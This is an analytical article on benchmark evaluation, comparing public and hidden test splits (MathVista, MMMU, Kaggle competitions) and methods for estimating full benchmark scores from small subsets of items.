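The shift to testmini began with the MathVista paper itself. Its best-known result, GPT-4V's 49.9% accuracy, is a testmini score. OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4V through an API, so the researchers entered the questions into a chatbot by hand, which was more manageable for testmini's 1,000 questions than for the hidden test's 5,141. The human baseline of 60.3%, from paid workers, is also a testmini score. A company that wants to compare its model with people or with GPT-4V therefore has to use the public subset. When GPT-4o scored 63.8% on testmini in May 2024, MathVista's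 makers announced that it had outperformed humans.

Testmini is also easier to use because developers calculate their own score and email it to the benchmark's makers with their results. For the hidden set, they email their answers and wait for the makers to score them. Lu and colleagues had promised an online evaluation platform, but the repository still listed automatic scoring as under construction after o1's release.

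Scores from 2025 and 2026 continue the pattern. The *MathVista* page on There's AI For That, which labels the benchmark testmini, collects the companies' own figures. It lists 86.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 84.3% for o4-mini, both from April 2025, and 73.7% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. LLM Stats' *MathVista-Mini Leaderboard* has 23 models, led by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with 90.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with 87.8%.

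Some sources now report MathVista scores without naming the subset. LLM Reference's *MathVista* page lists 90.7% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro, from the company's October 2026 model card, and describes the benchmark as having 6,141 problems. According to the page, ByteDance ran the evaluation internally. Since only MathVista's makers have the official test answers, the score almost certainly comes from the 1,000 questions in testmini.

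Researchers who study benchmarks also rely on the public subset. Stanford AIMS's *MathVista MINI* database holds about 253,000 responses from 263 test-takers to the 1,000 testmini questions. Such data would be useful for checking the difficulty of each question, but nothing comparable exists for the hidden set.

### Why the early agreement does not carry over

The nine pairs of scores show that the draw was fair, so the two parts are interchangeable, apart from sampling error, for a system whose developers ignored which questions were in testmini. The comparison can't show this for a system whose developers took those questions into account, because the gap between its scores then depends on how they built the system as well as on how Lu and colleagues divided the questions.

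A "frequent guess" baseline in the original paper illustrates the difference. It ignores the question and gives the most common answer in testmini for that type of question, such as option B when there are two options or 2 when the answer must be a whole number. It scored 26.3% on testmini and 23.48% on test, a larger gap than any of the nine real systems had. Random guessing scored 17.9% on both, so the baseline's lead over it fell from 8.4 points on testmini to 5.6 on test. The drop is 1.9 standard errors, so chance may account for some of it, but one would expect a drop because the guesses were chosen using testmini answers.

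Modern developers can fit their systems to testmini in subtler ways, and the likely size of the effect depends on the method. Choosing among finished variants adds little to the score. At 90% accuracy, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.95 points. By the formula in the previous section, the best of 20 equally good variants would score at most about 1.8 points too high. That is enough to reorder the top of the leaderboard, where 0.6 points separate Seed2.1-Pro from Kimi K2.5, but it explains hardly any of the rise from 49.9% to 90.7%. The obvious explanation for most of that rise is that models have become much better at reading images and doing mathematics.

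Exposure of the testmini answers could add to the difference between testmini and hidden-test scores. The answers have been available for download since October 2023, and although MathVista's licence forbids training on the dataset, copies can end up in training data by accident. A model that can solve 80% of such questions and has memorised the answers to half of testmini would score 90% on testmini but 80% on the hidden set. The early comparisons can't rule this out for current models because they used different models. Running a few current models on the 5,141 hidden questions would largely settle the matter, since a ten-point gap would be about nine standard errors with that many questions.

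### MMMU's validation and test sets

MMMU, another benchmark of questions with images, has many more paired scores, and they agree less closely. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 college-level questions in 30 subjects. Of these, 150 are examples to include in prompts, 900 are a validation set published with answers, and the remaining 10,500 are a test set whose answers are hidden.

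The validation set is stratified by subject but doesn't keep the test set's proportions. It has 30 questions for every subject, however many the subject has in the test set. Science and engineering cover 12 of the 30 subjects, so they make up 40% of the validation set, but they make up half of the test set. Models also tend to do worse in these two fields. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for instance, scored 36% in each on the test set, compared with 70% in the humanities and social sciences. This difference in proportions comes from the design of the split and makes the validation set easier for most models.

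The gaps differ depending on who ran the test. Yue and colleagues list both scores for ten multimodal models they tested themselves, and the mean gap is 1.1 points. Developers supplied the results for another seven of their own models, where the gaps range from 4.3 to 6.4 points, with a mean of 5.0. The standard error of a single gap is at most about 1.7 points.

The mix of disciplines explains part of the gap. Reweighting each model's test results to match the validation set's mix shows how large a gap the mix alone would produce. For the ten models that the makers tested, the mix alone would account for 0.9 points on average, nearly the whole gap. For the seven others, it would account for 2.0 points, which leaves about 3 points unexplained.

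Tuning on the validation set could explain the remainder, and it would have broken no rule, since Yue and colleagues recommend the set for choosing a model's settings. But the groups are hard to compare, because nine of the ten models that the makers tested scored below 36% on validation, and weak models that are mostly guessing have less room for a gap of any kind. The conference version of the paper (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2024) adds two fairly weak models with results from their developers, and those gaps are only 2.2 and 1.3 points. The best evidence for tuning is GPT-4V, the one strong model that the makers ran themselves. It scored 56.8% on validation and 55.7% on test, a gap of 1.1 points where the mix alone predicts 2.3, so the validation questions were evidently not easier for every strong model. A single model with a standard error of 1.7 points can't show much more than that.

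As with MathVista, reporting on MMMU moved to the public part, the validation set. In the same list of results, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o have validation scores but no test scores, and the human experts answered only the validation questions. LLM Stats' *MMMU (validation)* page adds a later score, 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

MMMU's makers gave up the hidden test set on February 12, 2026, when they published the answers to all 10,500 test questions. MMMU's code repository now has instructions for developers to score their own models. Ten weeks later, the makers corrected the answer options of a psychology question in the test set, according to the copy of the dataset's description on Awesome Papers' *MMMU* page. Developers can now measure the gap between validation and test scores for any model without anyone's help. But if a model was trained after the release, its training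 data may include both sets of answers, so a small gap would no longer show that the model had not seen them.

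## Small subsets built to predict the full score

MathVista's testmini contains about one in six of the benchmark's questions. Developers who test dozens of versions of a model often want a much smaller subset, of perhaps 100 items, that gives a score close to the full benchmark's. The score on 100 randomly chosen items has a standard error of up to 5 points. Researchers have tried to reduce this error by choosing items using results from models already tested on the whole benchmark. This works well for new models that resemble the earlier ones, but often badly for much stronger ones.

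### Ways of choosing the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random and average the results. A stratified sample instead draws items from each of several groups, which can be topics or levels of difficulty. Grouping by difficulty, measured by how many earlier models failed an item, may separate the items a new model will solve from those it won't better than grouping by topic does.

Clustering uses the earlier results in more detail. Suppose 300 models have been run on a benchmark. Each item then has a list of 300 ones and zeros that records which models solved it, and two items are close together if mostly the same models solved both. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the items into, say, 100 clusters, and the researcher keeps the item nearest the centre of each one. If a cluster contains 3% of the benchmark, the item kept from it counts for 3% of the estimated score.

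These lists are long and noisy, because a model sometimes guesses right or slips on an easy question. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that exam designers use for tests such as the SAT, reduces them to a few numbers. In the one-parameter version, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty β, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most likely.

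The fitted difficulties allow predictions about items that a new model has not answered. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a new model's answers to a small sample suggest an ability of 1. Its chances of answering the three kinds of items correctly are 88%, 73% and 50%, so its predicted score is the average, 70%.

The one-parameter version assumes that the same items are hard for all models. A model trained mainly on code may violate this assumption by solving hard programming questions and failing easy history questions. Multidimensional versions therefore give each model several abilities and each item weights for how much it depends on each ability.

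### tinyBenchmarks: from 14,000 questions to 100

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, combined clustering with multidimensional IRT. For MMLU, they worked as follows:

1. They collected the item-by-item results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that included MMLU, and set aside a quarter of the models to test the method.
2. They fitted an IRT model to the results of the other models. This described each question by at most 16 numbers, covering its difficulty and the abilities it requires.
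3. They sorted the roughly 14,000 questions into 100 clusters by these numbers and kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. A new model answers the 100 questions. Its score, weighted by cluster size, is the first estimate.
5. The same 100 answers indicate the model's abilities, and the IRT model predicts how it would do on all the other questions. This gives a second estimate.
6. The final estimate is λ times the first plus (1 − λ) times the second, where λ = b² / (v + b²). Here v is the variance of the first estimate and b is the typical bias of the IRT predictions.

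The last step relies more on the actual answers when there are many of them, which makes v small, or when the IRT model predicts poorly, which makes b large.

The estimates for the models set aside were off by about 2 points on average, and by more than 4 points for only one model. A random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and halving that error would take 400 questions. The method did about as well when Polo and colleagues set aside the newest quarter of the models instead of a random quarter. They also tried 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance. For these models, clustering on the raw lists of right and wrong answers lost accuracy, while clustering on the IRT numbers lost only a little.

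Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended regularly updating the chosen questions using results from newer models. Two years later, Das and colleagues tested the published subsets on seven open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. The average error on MMLU was 5.26 points, and the estimate for one model was off by 17.05 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average error was 4.68 points.

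Random samples of 100 questions would miss these models' scores by about 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.6 on GSM8K on average, so the carefully chosen questions seem to have lost their advantage. There are only seven models, and their errors may be related because they all answered the same questions. Still, the 17-point miss is more than three standard errors for a random sample of this size, so an unlucky choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

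### Predicting models better than any seen before

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents the main challenge to these methods. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from 83 to 448 models. Each method had to predict the full score of each "target" model from only 50 of its answers, and could also use the full results of some "source" models.

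Zhang and colleagues divided the models into sources and targets in two ways. In the first, a random three-quarters of the models were sources and the rest were targets, so the two groups were alike. In the second, the weakest half were sources and the strongest 30% were targets, as when a developer tests a new model that is better than all its predecessors. The table shows the average error in points for six of the methods.

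| Method, with 50 items | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustered items, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Clustering and IRT, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

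The regression methods use the source models' results to learn a formula that converts 50 right or wrong answers into a full score. For models similar to the source models, applying such a formula to randomly chosen items beat the more elaborate methods of choosing items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items matters little and that most of the gain comes from learning how the 50 answers relate to the full score.

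For stronger models, that learned relationship no longer holds. As an extreme case, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, including 400 that no earlier model could solve. A new model solves half of those 400 and all the others, so its true score is 80%. The 400 unsolved questions have identical records, so clustering groups them together and keeps a single representative, which counts for 40% of the score. The new model's estimate will be either 60% or 100%, depending on whether it solves that one question. A regression would give no weight to any unsolved question in its sample, because the result never varied among the source models, so the new model would get no credit for solving it. IRT can identify the 400 questions as hard but can't determine which are harder. A random sample of 100 questions would contain about 40 of the unsolved ones and would typically miss the true score by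 about 4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the sources, based on how often two models were both right or both wrong beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two models with 70% accuracy would agree on 58% of items by chance. If they agree on 79%, which is halfway between 58% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Nearly every method except the plain random average tended to have larger errors for targets less similar to the sources. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, which proposes choosing a separate subset for each model, likewise finds that assuming new models will answer like earlier ones does not generalize well.

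The combination of clustering and IRT held up better than regression because it gives some weight to the new model's actual answers, but it no longer did better than a plain random sample. The second comparison is harsher than the test by date in *tinyBenchmarks*, where the newest models weren't necessarily better than all the older ones, which may be why Polo and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy.

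The one method that still beat the plain average for stronger models uses predictions only as a correction. From the source models' results, it predicts how the new model will do on each item, and then computes

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sample)

where n is the number of sampled items and N is the size of the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 60% on 50 of 1,000 items, and the predictions average 65% for those 50 but 61% for the rest. The sample was probably a little easy, so the estimate falls to 56.2%. Useless predictions add little or no correction on average, and the estimate stays close to the sample score. For stronger models, the gain over a plain average was 13% with 50 items but only 2% with 200.

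A simpler approach is to take a plain average over more randomly chosen items. Zhang and colleagues write that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averaged results support this for stronger models, where the plain average with 100 items was off by 3.1 points, less than any method with 50. But for similar models, regression with 50 items did better, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.3 for a plain average with 100.

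### Choosing items by their content

Another response is to choose items without using past results. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. They clustered the items by these ratings, then combined a model's weighted score on representative items from the clusters with a prediction based on how well the model did at each level of demand. The average error in the predicted full score was 3.2 points with 0.25% of the Open LLM Leaderboard's questions (about 70 out of 29,000), and 2.9 points with 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

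This method works for a new benchmark that no model has been tested on. It can also distinguish between questions that every earlier model failed, which methods based on past results can't do. Its accuracy depends on whether the 16 ratings capture what makes a question hard for a future model.

### MINCE: how many items instead of which

MINCE, a method by Das and colleagues, uses past results only to decide how large a random subset should be. For each candidate size, the researchers drew 10,000 random subsets and recorded each subset's largest error across seven models. They stopped increasing the size once another step lowered the 95th percentile of these errors by less than one point.

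This gave subsets of 250 of the 541 items in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 400 of the 1,319 in GSM8K. The subsets for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, had 1,500 questions each, drawn from more than 12,000 in each benchmark. At these sizes, clustering questions by their text did about as well as random sampling, as did stratifying in the MMLU comparison described earlier. The average errors were 1.4 to 1.5 points on IFEval and 1.5 to 1.6 on GSM8K, whichever method the researchers used.

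The subsets also worked for four models that had not been used to set the subset sizes, the largest with 141 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.70 points on MMLU, 1.55 on GSM8K and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro. This is to be expected, because a random sample favours no particular generation of models. On MMLU, the standard error formula alone predicts an average error of about 0.9 points.

The exact subset sizes depend partly on the step size used in the search, because it affects when the stopping rule is met. On MMLU, Das and colleagues added 500 questions at a time. If errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, steps of 100 would have stopped the search at about 400 questions, where the 95th percentile error would be about twice as large as at 1,500. They report a twelfth of tinyBenchmarks' error on MMLU, but they used 15 times as many questions, which alone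 would cut the error of a random sample to about a quarter.

### A dozen tasks for a software agent

Agents that repair software are much more expensive to test. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of the agent OpenHands on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each a real problem report from a software project. One run used 335 million to 945 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), depending on the model. Developers who want to test every change to an agent can't afford to run many tasks each time.

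Ayyad and colleagues used records from 58 runs and always chose the subset from earlier runs before testing it on later ones. They studied repeated runs of the same agent, changes of the underlying model, and changes of the whole agent framework. For the model and framework changes, they built 1,000 artificial test suites of 250 tasks each, so a 5% subset had only about 12 tasks. They compared random sampling with stratifying tasks either by software project or by consistency, which is the number of earlier runs that solved each task. With three earlier runs, tasks fall into four groups, solved zero, one, two or three times.

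The table gives the typical root-mean-square error of a 5% subset, in points.

| What changed between runs | Random | Stratified by project | Stratified by consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| The model | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| The agent framework | 10.5 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The repeated runs used larger suites, so the rows can be compared only by how much stratifying reduced the error. Stratifying by consistency halved the error when nothing had changed and reduced it by about a third when the model changed. Since variance is the square of the error, past results accounted for about three-quarters of the variance when nothing had changed and about half when the model changed. Stratifying by project made almost no difference.

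Even the best of these methods could be far off. When the model or framework changed, the largest error across the later runs was about 14 points for a typical draw of a 5% subset stratified by consistency, and 31 to 35 points for the worst of 500 draws. With 30% of the tasks, these errors fell to about 5 and 11 points. These figures summarise many suites, and errors in single cases can be larger. In one case, an agent using the model Kimi K2 solved all 12 tasks in the subset but only 43% of the full suite.

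Ayyad and colleagues improved on this by comparing the agent's trajectories, step-by-step logs of what it did. Within each consistency group, they picked the tasks whose logs were closest to the group's average. For subsets of 5% and 10%, this reduced the average error by 3 to 11% and the largest error by 4 to 11% compared with a typical random draw from the same groups. They also report a reduction of 38 to 46% compared with an unlucky draw, but the typical draw is the fairer test of how well the method chooses tasks.

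### Why stratifying helped the agents

Das and colleagues found that stratifying makes no difference, while Ayyad and colleagues found that it cuts the error by a third or more. Much of the difference comes from what they stratified by. Das and colleagues used categories such as school subjects, which are a weak guide to what a model will solve. Stratifying the agent tasks by software project, the nearest equivalent, didn't help either. Past results are a far better guide, especially when the new system is a modified version of the old one.

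Whether stratifying by past results is worthwhile also depends on the size of the subset. If it removed half of the variance on MMLU, it would lower the average error of a 1,500-question subset from 0.85 points to 0.6, which few developers would notice. For a subset of 12 agent tasks, the same proportional reduction would lower the error by more than 3 points. Developers can instead reduce the error on MMLU by adding multiple-choice questions, which use few tokens, whereas each additional agent task uses roughly a million.

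### Drift without tuning

None of these errors required anyone to tune a system on the subset or train on its answers. The subset stayed the same while the models changed. One of Das and colleagues' results suggests that such errors can occur even with a random subset. Phi-4-mini scored 1.8 points higher on the 250 IFEval items in the subset than on all 541. A compressed version, which stores its parameters with less precision, scored 8.2 points lower on the subset than on the full test, a gap of more than three standard errors. Das and colleagues attribute this gap to an interaction between the compression and this type of task.

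Predictions from whole benchmarks also depend on past models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and used a model's known scores to predict its missing ones. With five benchmarks as input, the median error was 3.93 points, but they chose those five using the same scores they then predicted.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a stricter test on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because they counted each known score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 25 scores, knowing ten would make 40% of the predictions perfect. They say their choice of benchmarks is specific to the current data and advise repeating the selection when the data change.

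The same drift could affect a benchmark whose makers choose the public subset to match the full scores of existing models. Those models would score about the same on the public subset and the hidden set, but later models could score quite differently on the two (a split difference) because the subset represents the hardest items poorly.

Readers could also easily mistake such a gap for overfitting or exposure. The usual check is to run older, untuned models on the public and hidden parts, but it fails here because the makers chose the subset so that those models would show no gap. A random subset avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to any particular models.

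## Competitions with public and private leaderboards

In Kaggle competitions, thousands of people tune their systems on a random part of a test set. Participants receive a training set with answers and a test set without them. The test set is a shuffled mix of public and private items, and Kaggle does not reveal which are which. Participants submit predictions for every item. Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score, which determines leaderboard rank until the deadline. Kaggle then releases the private scores, which decide the winner.

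Unlike MathVista's testmini, the public part of a Kaggle test set comes without answers. Participants learn about the answers only through their scores, so they can't train on them, but they can still overfit by picking the best of many submissions or by adapting to the feedback. Most competitions divide the items at random, so neither the public nor the private part should be systematically harder. Selection bias and adaptive overfitting are therefore the likely causes of any gap between public and private scores that is too large to be sampling error.

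### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's published records to compare public and private leaderboard scores across 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions before its deadline. Accuracy was the metric in 34 competitions, and the other 86 used one of four other metrics.

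For the accuracy competitions, the researchers first plotted every submission's private score against its public score. If overfitting were widespread, the public scores of later submissions would keep rising while their private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the line fitted through the points ran close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, which participants had probably tuned the most. This test is stricter because submissions chosen for their high public scores should show some selection bias even if nobody adapted to the feedback. The table gives the results for the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. The standard errors, in percentage points, are for the gap of a single submission with 50% accuracy, the level at which they are largest.

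| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Standard error of a gap | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | 0.14 | Scores nearly equal |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | 0.24 | Public about 1 point higher |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | 0.90 | Private about 1 point higher |
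| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | 0.08 | Scores nearly equal |

For the third test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This p-value takes the number of mistakes a submission made on the whole test set and assumes that the items were split at random into public and private parts of the actual sizes. Without overfitting, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

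Most of the four competitions had too many small p-values. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest, and the p-values for teams' first submissions were the closest to evenly spread. Overfitting would produce this order, since a first submission can't have adapted to any feedback. But the calculation assumes that each submission has its own random split, and they all share one. If hundreds of participants use the same software, their models will be similar, and an unlikely gap in one will also appear in the others. Large test sets also make the calculation very sensitive. In the Allstate competition, a gap of one point is about four standard errors, although it would rarely change anyone's view of a system.

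Roelofs and colleagues conclude that these competitions show little to no sign of substantial overfitting. The large test sets largely explain this result. The best-of-k formula implies that even if all 24,532 Allstate submissions had been equally good and independent, the best public score would have been only about 0.8 points too high.

Kaggle's records lack the detail needed to compute error bars for the other four metrics, but the plots for those metrics looked much the same. The study didn't cover competitions in which participants predict a quantity instead of a category, or competitions on other platforms.

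It also did not cover changes in rank, which Kaggle participants call "shake-up" and follow closely. When many submissions have nearly the same score, small random differences can move a team hundreds of places even without overfitting.

### Five exceptions

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each accuracy competition. Most of the averages were within two points of zero, with about as many above as below. In five competitions, public scores averaged more than two points higher than private scores.

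The competition with the largest average gap involved recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensor data, and its organisers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Another competition had about 4,000 test items, but these were far from independent because they were brain recordings from only seven people. Each of the other three had a very small public or private set. One had 90 public items, and the other two had 209 and 100 private items.

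Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove this kind of noise, because they are all scored on the same items. If the 90 public items happen to be easy, nearly every public score will be too high. The standard error from 90 items is up to 5.3 points.

In these five competitions, the gap was smaller among the best submissions, where one would expect overfitting to be worst. Roelofs and colleagues therefore don't count them as cases of adaptive overfitting. They acknowledge that a small test set makes it easier to identify the public items and overfit to them. They also looked for explanations after seeing the gaps, which makes it easier to explain away an inconvenient case.

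Nearly all the large gaps came from competitions that teachers run for their classes. These may get less quality control than competitions with prize money. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. Recent contests for language models and agents usually have far fewer, because each item costs more to write and run.

### AssetOpsBench: eleven scenarios in each part

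The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge tested AI agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as retrieving a chiller's sensor data or grouping repair orders. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams improved the instructions that turn a request into a plan, and in the execution track they improved the code that carries out the plan.

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report a correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores across 13 teams in the execution track. They conclude that a team's public standing doesn't predict how its system will do on hidden tasks. Two teams rose from 45.45 on the public tasks to 63.64 on the hidden ones, while the public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45.

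Each part had only 11 scenarios, and the score is the percentage the agent completed, so each scenario is worth 9.09 points. The two teams that rose went from five completed scenarios to seven, and the leader dropped from eight to five. For a system that completes about half of such scenarios, the difference between two scores, each based on 11 scenarios, has a standard error of 21 points, so a rise of 18 points or a fall of 27 is unremarkable.

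The lack of correlation is also weak evidence. With 13 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. With so few scenarios, the correlation would be low even if both parts measured exactly the same ability. A score on 11 scenarios has a standard error of 15 points. If the teams' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance in scores, and the expected correlation between the two parts is only about 0.3.

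In the planning track, four teams tied for the top public score of 72.73, or eight scenarios out of 11. An entry equivalent to the organisers' starting template also reached that score. Other teams wrote prompts up to 12 times as long without beating it. The three hardest public scenarios all involved work orders, and the leading entries may have missed these three. Three entries at or near the top of the public ranking completed seven, six and five of the hidden scenarios.

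Planning scores fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden part, compared with 1.4 points for execution. Selection bias probably contributed, because the organisers tested only each team's best public entry on the hidden part, and teams had made more submissions for planning than for execution. However, a single scenario that is harder for everyone can lower the average by up to nine points.

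The organisers had also paired public and hidden scenarios by hand instead of dividing the scenarios at random. For example, one public scenario was to find all events on a piece of equipment in June 2020, and its hidden partner was to find those in the first week of June. Other pairs were much less alike, so the public and hidden sets may differ in difficulty.

The hidden part also had less influence than a private leaderboard has on Kaggle. In each track, the organisers weighted the public score at 60% and the hidden score at 30%. The winner finished 0.23 points ahead of the runner-up, while success on one more hidden execution scenario would have added 1.6 points to the final score.

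### A reasoning contest decided by a few problems

In 2026, NVIDIA organised a Kaggle contest in which 4,355 teams taught a fixed language model to solve nine kinds of puzzle. Teams could submit only a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the model's parameters, and could not alter the code that ran the model. The hidden test had about 500 problems, generated by the same programs as the training data.

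In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Harsh Patel (2026) reported the public and private leaderboard scores for six of his own submissions and for a reference adapter that someone else had shared.

| Submission | Public | Private | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference adapter | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| v17 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| v18 | 0.848 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| EXP-138 | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.852 |
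| Unnamed, June 6 | 0.840 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| v15 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| v6_7 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The submission EXP-138 had the best private score but only the fourth-best public score. The reference adapter had the best public score and the second-worst private score. Harsh Patel says the reference adapter overfitted the public part of the test set, and that he missed a medal-class result because he chose by public score.

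Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests that each part had 250 problems. If so, the reference adapter's drop of 2.4 points is a difference of six problems, and EXP-138's rise of 1.6 points is a difference of four. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 250 problems is 3.2 points, so chance alone could explain either change.

The private score of 0.860 is also the highest of the seven submissions, so luck probably raised it. If the public and private parts of the hidden test are the same size, the average of a submission's two scores is its accuracy on the whole test, and three of the submissions tie at 0.852. Patel could hardly have known which of those three would score highest on the private part.

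The public scores were still useful for detecting larger differences. They correctly put v6_7 far below the rest, and the frozen base model had scored only 0.466. They were unreliable for ranking the top four submissions, whose public scores were each one problem apart.

About half of the teams scored at least 0.85, but only 66 scored above 0.87. This two-point gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 250 problems, which is 2.3 points. The order of some 2,000 teams on the private leaderboard was therefore also largely due to chance.

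Competitors also discussed a fallback rule for one kind of puzzle. The rule raised the public score but lowered the private one. Puzzles that require the model to guess an operation it has not seen make up 1.7% of the test. If the rule applied only to those puzzles, the rise in the public score would have depended on about four problems.

A small public set can also hide progress. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company's team was disheartened in the final days of an earlier Kaggle mathematics contest because its public score had stopped improving. The team then won by solving 34 of 50 unseen problems.

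### Which gains survive: 65 changes to one entry

The reasoning contest gives only seven pairs of scores. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, provides a much more detailed record of one participant's decisions in the UMUD Challenge on Kaggle. Participants had to measure muscle thickness and the length and angle of the muscle's fibre bundles from ultrasound images. There were 103 public images and 206 private ones. The score is an average error, so lower is better.

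Kooklan compared 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single change. In 45 pairs, the change improved both the public and private scores or worsened both. About half would be expected to agree if the public scores carried no information. Agreement depended strongly on how much the change affected the public score.

| Size of public effect | Changes | Same direction in private |
|---|---|---|
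| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 |

Whether an effect kept its direction also depended on the kind of change. When Kooklan changed how his entry combined its own predictions with those of other people's programs, 19 of 21 effects kept their direction. Of the 20 small corrections he tried late in the competition, only nine did, which is no better than chance.

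Some of these corrections rested on very few images. One lengthened the fibre measurements by 6% on two screen layouts that had only 20 images in total, and a random split would make about seven of those public. The corrections in Kooklan's final entry improved the public score by 0.00921 and worsened the private score by 0.00025. He attributes the public gain partly to selection, since these corrections were the best of about 20 he had tried.

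Kooklan had also prepared a second version as a safeguard against overfitting, which replaced the corrections for individual layouts with one overall adjustment to length. It scored worse on the private leaderboard than the version with individual corrections. He had chosen the size of the overall adjustment using the same 103 images, so the simpler version was also at risk of overfitting to them.

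Large changes in the public score could also mislead competitors. Kooklan kept an older model for detecting fibre bundles because two newer ones had worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009, but both would have improved the private score.

The final entry scored 0.239 on the public leaderboard and 0.276 on the private one, a gap of 0.037. Kooklan's late corrections account for only about 0.009 of it. Another participant's program, which he ran unchanged, had a similar gap of 0.034. The private images may have been harder, or the other participant may have tuned that program on the public scores too. An early version of Kooklan's entry, without the length formula that he later tuned on the leaderboard, had almost no gap. That points towards tuning, but the organisers haven't published how they divided the images, and the evidence comes from a single participant.

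### AI agents that choose their own submissions

AI agents can now do the tuning themselves. MLE-bench gives them 75 past Kaggle competitions, in which they write programs, train models and choose a final submission. They estimate each program's quality on a validation set taken from the training data, without seeing the test scores.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents lose by relying on these estimates. They used 22 of the competitions, gave each agent 24 hours, and repeated the runs with up to 20 random seeds. The agents judged their programs by five-fold cross-validation: they divided the training data into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and averaged the results. At the end, they submitted the program with the highest validation score.

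The researchers then picked, from all the programs an agent had written, the one with the best test score. This would have raised the share of runs that earned a Kaggle medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Without this selection, their best agent earned a medal in 47.7% of runs. In one agent's runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

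They also let agents use test scores throughout the search, which raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points. For the two agents with more elaborate search methods, using test scores only to pick the final program produced all of this gain. For the two that always built on their current best program, it produced more than 60%. Most of the loss therefore came from the final choice, since the agents had usually written a better program but failed to pick it.

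These figures overstate what a better way of choosing programs could achieve. The researchers used the same test set to pick the best program and to award the medal, so the chosen program's test score also has a selection bias.

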